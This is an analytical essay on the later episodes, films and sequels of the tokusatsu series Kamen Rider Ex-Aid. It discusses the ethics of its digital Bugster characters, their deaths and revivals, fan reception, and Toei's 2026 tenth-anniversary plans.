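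Masamune's demands on Hiiro escalate. In episode 37 Taiga nearly dies fighting Graphite, and Hiiro is the only surgeon who can save him. Masamune threatens to delete Saki unless Hiiro lets Taiga die on the table. The Tokusatsu Network's preview of episode 38 described the dilemma as whether to save Taiga's life in surgery or take it. Hiiro completes the operation successfully, and Masamune deletes Saki's data in front of him. Afterwards Hiiro sends Emu away and sobs in the rain.

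Masamune deleted Saki, and nothing indicates that she was suffering as a file. TV Tropes makes the decision sound more like Hiiro's than it was when it suggests that he in effect performed euthanasia, letting her go because Masamune would have kept her captive forever. A simpler explanation is enough: Hiiro could save the patient in front of him and had only a blackmailer's promise about Saki. Her father had already said that Hiiro should move on.

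### Parad's fear

By now Masamune is also targeting Parad, because killing him would stop Emu from using Hyper Muteki. Hyper Muteki works only if Emu carries Parad's virus, so in episode 36 Emu tricked Parad into rejoining his body. Parad was delighted that Emu had finally played with him.

In episode 39, from July 2017, Masamune infects Nico with the Gamedeus virus. Defeating Gamedeus would cure her, but the doctors can't summon him until they have destroyed both Graphite and Parad, and Masamune offers to help. Kuroto instead proposes letting Nico die and bringing her back as a Bugster, since her data is safely stored in the game. According to TV Tropes' *Recap / Kamen Rider Ex Aid Ep 39 Goodbye Me*, everyone is appalled, and Kiriya, who has been through this himself, objects most loudly. They have good reasons to refuse, because Nico hasn't agreed to it and her return would depend on the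 man who held Saki hostage.

Meanwhile, Parad is so distraught that his hands shake. Masamune has told him that he is only a boss character, made to be destroyed. Parad takes Graphite's Bugvisor and sets out to face Cronus, but Emu finds him first and challenges him to a final fight.

Emu is invincible, and he keeps walking as Parad attacks with all his strength. He tells Parad that his fear comes from a car accident that nearly killed Emu as a boy, when he stumbled into the road with a headache caused by the infection. Parad begs for his life. Emu repeats what Parad told his own victims, that losers deserve a loser's ending. Parad screams and throws a last feeble punch, and Emu destroys him.

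In episode 40, Emu tells Poppy that he absorbed Parad into his own body at the last moment. He has since brought Parad back out with *Mighty Brothers XX*, the cartridge that splits Emu in two. Emu wanted Parad to understand what a life is worth. According to the Japanese synopsis in TheTVDB's *運命のreboot!* (2022), Emu felt the terror too, because the two are practically one.

Emu had some reason to think that nothing gentler would work. Parad had killed players for fun. He grieved for Lovrica, but in episode 35 he still asked Emu to help him delete Kiriya. Emu refused, saying that even Lovrica's death hadn't taught Parad to value people's lives. Emu could have tried to write remorse into Parad with Reprogramming. Frightening him was cruel, but it let him draw his own conclusions, which showed him more respect than Emu showed Poppy or Kiriya.

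If Emu had done this to a human prisoner, it would be a mock execution, a form of torture. Sharing the terror doesn't excuse him, since he knew how it would end and Parad did not. Masamune had also used the fear of death to control Parad, and during the fight Parad could not tell that Emu's purpose was different.

It isn't clear that the fear taught him anything. Parad had been terrified of dying since episode 32, and it had only made him want to survive. He hadn't considered that Tsuji and the other players had felt the same way. When Emu brings him back, he doesn't apologise. He runs to Graphite, who says he was getting worried. Parad comes round only after Poppy tells him that he has always looked up to Emu, and Emu explains himself and offers to help him atone. Perhaps he could take this in only because of what he had just been through, but it is at least as likely that forgiveness was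 the main reason he changed.

Emu teaches the lesson better in episode 41, after 40 episodes in which Bugsters died so that humans could live. When Masamune attacks, Parad, a Bugster, tries to shield Emu, but the doctor takes the blow to protect him. TV Tropes' *Heartwarming / Kamen Rider Ex-Aid* quotes Emu telling Parad to care about his own life too.

### Graphite's choice

Emu and Parad beat Masamune and destroy his master cartridge. In his fury he gains a new power, Reset, which returns the world to a point before Emu received Hyper Muteki. Nico is no longer ill, and Kuroto recovers most of the lives he has lost. Saki's data should also be restored, since Masamune deleted it after that point, and TV Tropes counts her among the people Emu later vows to save.

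Graphite is now the last boss between the doctors and Gamedeus. Emu, Parad and Poppy ask him to join them. Poppy says she wants him to be happy, and Parad tells him they are still friends. Graphite turns them down and goes to fight Hiiro and Taiga, who have both hated him since Saki vanished.

They beat Graphite, and he accepts defeat. Nico moves in for the final blow, but Masamune stops time because Graphite's death would bring the game closer to its end. Graphite can move during a Pause because he took a sample of Gamedeus's virus into his body in episode 34. Furious at the interference, he attacks Masamune to restart time, then takes Nico's attack. His last words, in TV Tropes' version, are "Thank you for fulfilling my purpose as an enemy."

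Graphite's death is difficult to judge. Parad was horrified when Masamune told him that bosses exist to be destroyed, but Graphite believes much the same about himself and dies smiling. Somebody designed him for a dragon-hunting game, so his satisfaction could be part of the design, and a maker doesn't benefit a creature by building it to enjoy its own destruction.

His friends have just offered Graphite a real alternative, though, and he has lived long enough to know what he is refusing. He also dies defying his supposed owner, who wants to keep him alive as stock. It seems right to respect his decision, and still to wish that someone had made him with more than one idea of a good life.

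### The last game

Gamedeus appears at the end of episode 41, and in episode 42 his virus is spreading through the population. Kiriya and Kuroto make an antivirus cartridge, *Doctor Mighty XX*, by fighting each other, which uses up most of Kuroto's lives. The cartridge weakens Gamedeus, but Masamune absorbs the boss into his body. In episode 43, according to The Tokusatsu Network, the Gamedeus virus makes everyone relapse and causes another panic at the hospital. Parad blames himself for having released the game.

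In episode 44, Poppy breaks herself up into particles that fall over the city and spread the cure. She says goodbye to each of her friends and asks Kuroto to stop causing trouble and make games that make people smile. He is close to tears. Parad then uses the antivirus cartridge to hold Gamedeus while the others separate Masamune from him. Both Bugsters vanish. Parad hopes this makes up for a little of what he did, and tells Emu that playing together was the most fun he ever had.

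Both volunteer to die, and Parad knows exactly what he is afraid of losing. Even so, the two who die were never human. Kuroto and Kiriya, who became Bugsters only after dying as humans, both survive, as do all the human doctors. Only three episodes earlier, Emu had told Parad to look after his own life. A sceptical viewer could say that the series now treats Bugsters like Parad as friends, but still as more expendable than characters who are or once were human.

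The final episode, which aired on 27 August 2017, opens with Masamune triumphant. With Parad gone, Emu can no longer transform, as The Tokusatsu Network noted in its preview. He charges at Masamune without armour and finds that he can move while time is frozen. He damages Masamune's belt, time starts again, and the Riders defeat Masamune together.

Masamune refuses to accept the result. He puts the *Kamen Rider Chronicle* cartridge back into his broken device, which releases a lethal dose of the virus and kills him. He had always treated the people who vanished as his property, and he makes sure that nobody else can have them, since the only means of unlocking their data is lost when he dies. They are still in the Proto Gashats, complete as far as anyone knows, but nobody can open the files. Among them is the grandson of an old woman who had played the game to get him back.

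Tsukuru Koboshi, Burgermon's old host, takes over Genm Corp. and gives the Proto Gashats to CR. At a press conference, officials assure the public that the epidemic is over. Emu adds that CR will now look for a way to restore everyone who disappeared, though he doesn't say when or whether it will work. He promises the families much less than Lovrica and Masamune did, but unlike them, he isn't selling anything. His announcement means that CR now regards the vanished as patients.

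It also leaves the families unsure whether to mourn. Haima still grieves for Saki, and Hiiro comforts him. Taiga opens a clinic for Game Disease.

Some time later, Emu hears Poppy's voice at CR and rushes to her. Kuroto has rebuilt her from a fragment of data she left in his hand. Kuroto points out that Emu could not have transformed in the last battle unless Parad had infected him again. The last speck of Parad had landed in Emu's hand, and now Parad steps out of him, surprised to be alive. Although Emu is a doctor who treats Game Disease, he is overjoyed to have caught it.

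## Films, sequels and reception: 2017 to 2026

*True Ending*, the film version of the series, opened on 5 August 2017, three weeks before the last episode, but takes place a few days after it. Parad and Poppy, both Bugsters, are alive in the film, so people who saw it in early August already knew they would come back. Toei filmed it when only 35 episodes were out. In The Tokusatsu Network's *Kamen Rider Ex-Aid Cast Gather for Roundtable Interview* (2017), Shouma Kai, who plays Parad, said he had struggled to play a reformed character before filming the two episodes in which Parad reforms.

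### A daughter in virtual reality

The film's patient is Madoka Hoshi, a girl with a brain tumour. Her estranged father, Kagenari Nagumo, attacks the hospital as the ninja Kamen Rider Fuma and spreads a new strain of the Bugster virus. Madoka and the other victims fall into comas and wake up in a virtual world, where Poppy finds her friends cheerfully taking part in a school festival.

Nagumo has done this for his daughter, Madoka, who has little chance of surviving treatment and would have to live with complications if she did. In virtual reality she can be happy without enduring either. Masamune also talked about making medicine obsolete, but he wanted to own people, whereas Nagumo wants to spare his daughter pain. The blog review DryedMangoez's *Kamen Rider Ex-Aid* (2018) argues that the series never really introduced the idea of dying people living on inside a game, and that a story like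 Madoka's would have made Emu's promise to restore the vanished more believable. That overlooks Kuroto's terminally ill mother, Sakurako, though the series spends very little time on her.

The people who vanished playing *Kamen Rider Chronicle* left no bodies, but Madoka is lying in a hospital bed with the tumour still growing. If her mind still depends on her brain, the virtual world is only a pleasant place to wait for death, and her father is keeping her from the one treatment that might help. If it doesn't, he has found a way for her to outlive the disease.

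Emu goes in after her with a new cartridge from Kuroto, *Mighty Creator VRX*, and creates an exit. The others leave through it, but Madoka refuses. Johnny Maxima, a games executive who has been helping Nagumo for his own purposes, then takes the powers she has developed in the virtual world and becomes a new version of Gamedeus. Madoka's condition gets worse, so Hiiro, Emu and Poppy operate on her, and the operation succeeds. Emu tells Nagumo that what Madoka really wanted was for her father to be happy, and that she needs him beside her to wake up. He goes to her, and she wakes up.

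Emu's answer gives no reason to think that a virtual life is worse than an ordinary one. He objects that Nagumo misjudged his daughter Madoka, who was living in the perfect world for her father's sake. That is a good objection to what Nagumo did to her. A simpler objection applies to what he did to everyone else, since most of them weren't dying and nobody asked them. But Madoka said she wanted to stay, and the doctors went ahead based on what Emu took to be her true wish. She is a child in a coma, so any hospital would probably have done the same. Still, this is the third time, after Poppy and Kiriya, that Emu has trusted his own reading of someone's mind over what they said.

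A patient who understood the odds and still chose the virtual world would be much harder to argue against, as would Nagumo if the operation had failed.

My Shiny Toy Robots' review of *True Ending*, *Movie REVIEW* (2018), calls virtual reality "just a gimmick" and describes Madoka as more of a plot device than a character. DryedMangoez liked the film better than the end of the series. Both are partly right, because Nagumo has a better motive than any earlier villain, but the film spends so little time in Madoka's world that it is hard to judge whether her life there would have been good.

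The film is also careless with its Bugsters. Halfway through, Kuroto and Parad sacrifice themselves to hold Maxima back, and Emu cries in the rain. My Shiny Toy Robots complains that nobody mentions either of them again until the monster spits them out alive.

*True Ending* took about $5.1 million at the box office. It shared a double bill with a film from another Toei series, *Uchu Sentai Kyuranger*, so the figure doesn't show how many people came for *Ex-Aid*.

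### Another Ending

Takahashi also wrote *Another Ending*, a film trilogy that Toei released in a few cinemas in February and March 2018 and then on disc. The story is set two years later, when CR has still not restored the people stored in the Proto Gashats and Kuroto has escaped from a digital prison.

In the first film, *Brave & Snipe*, Saki and Lovrica both return, and Lovrica manipulates her. For Hiiro this repeats Masamune's blackmail, because someone is again using Saki. Lovrica's return also weakens one of the most frightening moments in the series, since even a death during a Pause now looks reversible.

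The second film, *Para-DX with Poppy*, focuses most on CR's promise to the families. Saiko Yaotome, a specialist in regenerative medicine, has worked with Genm Corp. on the game *Let's Make a Bugster*, in which the player raises a Bugster until it becomes human. If that works, the same method might give the vanished their bodies back. Emu tests the game with Parad while Saiko raises Poppy.

Becoming human would be a recovery for the vanished, but it is less obvious why Parad or Poppy should want it. Neither has ever been human, and by the end of the series their friends had accepted them as they were. The game implies that a Bugster is an unfinished person, which is an odd step back for a doctor who had been so happy to have Parad in his body again.

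The trial goes wrong before anyone has to discuss this. The Parad Emu is raising turns out to be a double, Black Parad, while the real one is a prisoner elsewhere. Emu gets shot, and Saiko is secretly working with Kuroto. My Shiny Toy Robots' *Movie REVIEW* (2018) of this second film says the double has none of the original's personality and that the contrast shows how far Parad has come, now that he "truly values life". Like Saki's empty body in episode 34, the double is a reason not to identify people by appearance.

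Masamune is also alive again, now as the frightened pawn of his son Kuroto, who couldn't let go of his dead mother, Sakurako. According to TV Tropes' *YMMV / Kamen Rider Ex-Aid*, a page of fan opinion, the trilogy shows that Masamune loved his wife enough to accept her death. If so, he sold other families the hope of getting their dead back without ever wanting it for himself.

In the last film, *Genm vs. Lazer*, Kuroto releases a game called *Zombie Chronicle* worldwide. Kiriya, whom he murdered in episode 12, fights him with the help of a message from Masamune. After going through many lives, Kuroto dies, apparently for good. Kiriya becomes human again, which Saiko's game was supposed to make possible.

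Kiriya gives something up by becoming human, because he will now age and die. Hayato Onozuka, who plays him, told the 2017 roundtable that a Bugster has no blood, does not age and has no natural lifespan. The film treats the change as a happy ending, and it may well be one for Kiriya, who never chose to become a Bugster. But if a Bugster's life is worth as much as a human's, it is a little strange that the best reward the story can offer a Bugster is to become human.

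### The villain who kept coming back

The sequel novel *Mighty Novel X* makes Emu's father the accidental creator of the virus. Kuroto and Masamune Dan both claimed to own the Bugsters because they had made them or paid for them. If the novel is right, that claim is weak even by their own standard, because the virus was someone else's work before Kuroto found it.

Kuroto returned from the dead in a 2021 web special, *Kamen Rider Genms -The Presidents-*, alongside Masamune and Gai Amatsu, a company president from Takahashi's later series *Kamen Rider Zero-One*. In The Tokusatsu Network's *Kamen Rider Genms -The Presidents- The CEO Trio Interview* (2021), Gai's actor, Nachi Sakuragi, said that Gai has the Bugster virus and is in pain when he transforms. Tetsuya Iwanaga, who plays Kuroto, promised a moment between father and son unlike any in *Ex-Aid*. Takahashi wrote a sequel special the following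 year, and My Shiny Toy Robots remarked of Kuroto's reappearance that "you can rarely keep a good villain down".

Toei has a commercial reason to keep reviving Kuroto. My Shiny Toy Robots' *Toybox REVIEW* (2018), which covers one of his many action figures, calls him by far the most popular thing about the series. Toei is judging characters by their value, much as Masamune did when he discontinued those who had lost theirs. It would be unfair to make too much of this, since a long-running franchise can hardly do otherwise, but the character who did most to make death seem trivial is also the one revived most often.

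### What viewers argued about

Kiriya's death aired on Christmas Day 2016. In The Tokusatsu Network's *Ex-Aid's Hiroki Iijima and Hayato Onozuka Interviewed on Kamen Sentai Gorider*, Onozuka, who plays Kiriya, said he "felt a little guilty", and Iijima, who plays Emu, found it hard to see children receiving toys of Kiriya's Rider form that day. Onozuka joked that he wasn't pleased to find the character more popular after he had left. According to TV Tropes, some fans thought Kiriya's story was complete, others thought he died too early or that the writers had killed the wrong character, and some Japanese parents objected to the date.

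Kuroto's return as a comic figure with 99 lives also split viewers. Some enjoyed the shouting, while others, according to TV Tropes, saw a caricature who existed to hand the heroes new equipment. Much of the comedy originated on set. Iwanaga told the roundtable that the crew wanted something different from the script, and that they killed Kuroto so often that they had to keep a tally for the writer. He said that Kuroto's father had killed him more than 20 times.

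In episode 41, Kuroto dies of exhaustion twelve times in a row, mostly off screen, and gets up refreshed each time. TV Tropes describes the scene as hilarious, while noting that death from overwork is a real problem in Japan. The joke works because viewers accept Kuroto's view that he is the same man each time he revives. If each new Kuroto is a copy, twelve people worked themselves to death in that scene. *Another Ending* later explains that Kuroto had never changed and was clowning to put the others off their guard.

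The most important disagreement here is over the revival of Poppy and Parad in the final episode. Some fans think it undermines what the series says about mortality. Others don't mind, because both characters had to be alive for *True Ending*, or because, as TV Tropes puts it, "they're video game characters".

The first defence explains why Toei needed the revival but doesn't make it good storytelling. The second concedes too much, since the series had spent months persuading viewers that a video game character's death matters. A better defence is that the revival follows rules in place since the first half of the series. A Bugster can return if some of its data survives, and in both cases some did. Neither Bugster knew that any would, so the revival doesn't make them less brave.

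The critics have a point about the drama, because a farewell loses much of its force when the audience expects a reunion. But the revival hardly refutes the lesson Emu taught Parad. That lesson was about players like Tsuji, who had one life each and lost it for Parad's amusement, and the finale does not bring Tsuji back.

DryedMangoez's complaint about the humans is more serious. The reviewer thought the series did a good job of contrasting the finality of death with the ease of a "Continue" in a game, but then contradicted itself by revealing that the victims were only stuck in cartridges. In the early episodes, everyone does mourn the vanished as dead. But for a family, having a son in a file that nobody can open is not an easy escape from death, and the finale does not present it as one. The complaint fits *Another Ending* better. TV Tropes reports that some fans pretend the story stopped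 before it, though they seem to object mainly to Kuroto becoming a villain again.

Most of this commentary is about characters, costumes, fights and pacing, and little of it is about digital minds as such. My Shiny Toy Robots (2017) comes closest. Its review of the whole series praises the show for "properly acknowledging [the Bugsters] as living beings in their own right" when it could have brushed them off as "bits of data". The Toku Source's *Kamen Rider Ex-Aid Series Review* (2017) describes finding Parad and Graphite weak characters at first, but rooting for both by the end and being moved by Graphite's death. These are good signs that the series got adults to care about its monsters. Neither review discusses whether a restored person is the same person, or who has the right to delete one.

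The 2017 roundtable gets nearer to that question. The interviewer says the film sets "human life" against "continuable data", and asks Onozuka whether Kiriya's consciousness changed when he went from human to Bugster. Onozuka says Kiriya had not wanted to die and now wants to support the progress of medicine. Ukyo Matsumoto, who plays Taiga, says Hiiro feels guilty for choosing to lose "Saki's data". Hiiro's guilt makes sense only if he thinks the data was Saki, or at least his last chance of getting her back.

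### Medicine or AI?

Takahashi has since written *Zero-One*, which began in 2019 and is openly about artificial intelligence. In it, humanoid robots work alongside people. Lyngle (2026), in *Yuya Takahashi and Naomi Takebe Discuss Kamen Rider's Newest Series*, asked him how his latest show, the spy story *Kamen Rider ZEZTZ*, differed from his earlier ones. Takahashi called *Zero-One* "AI-focused" and said *Ex-Aid* was "in the medical world".

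Takahashi was comparing settings and didn't mention Bugsters, so his remark doesn't rule out reading *Ex-Aid* as an AI story, but that is a viewer's interpretation and not how he describes the series himself. Reprogramming and Masamune's claim to own his characters apply to AI fairly easily. The Bugsters' life cycle is harder to apply, because nobody designed the first virus to think, and an ordinary Bugster survives only by taking a human's place. The doctors' hardest decisions come from this conflict between a patient and the Bugster making the patient ill, which is primarily a medical problem.

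### The tenth anniversary

On 2 October 2026, ten years after the first broadcast, Toei announced that it would put all 45 episodes on YouTube for free. Two episodes come out each Saturday, starting on 3 October, according to *【無料】『仮面ライダーエグゼイド』全45話がYouTubeで配信決定* (バスタ木工, 2026). On that schedule, the channel reaches episode 20 on 5 December and the finale in early March 2027. バスタ木工 also urges viewers to notice how seriously the series treats medicine, which the games and strange costumes tend to overshadow.

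In November the cast appeared in an official advertising campaign for Lifenet, a life insurance company. The campaign included the pipe from which Kuroto used to emerge after each death. Lifenet had already hired the actors for commercials that closely resembled *Ex-Aid*.

On 12 November Toei announced a new *Ex-Aid* production at a Tokyo screening of *Another Ending*, with six of the main cast present. バスタ木工 (2026), in *『仮面ライダーエグゼイド』ついに新作が制作決定*, reported no plot, format or date. On 3 December Toei revealed a new belt and a new design for Emu's armour. The design is based on the idea of a game whose graphics have improved over ten years, and the hero's hair is much fuller, according to バスタ木工 (2026) in *『仮面ライダーエグゼイド』放送10周年を機に名称不明の新ビジュアル&新ベルト解禁、髪がふさふさに*. Toei has hidden most of the form's name so that fans can guess it, and has not said how the new armour will appear.
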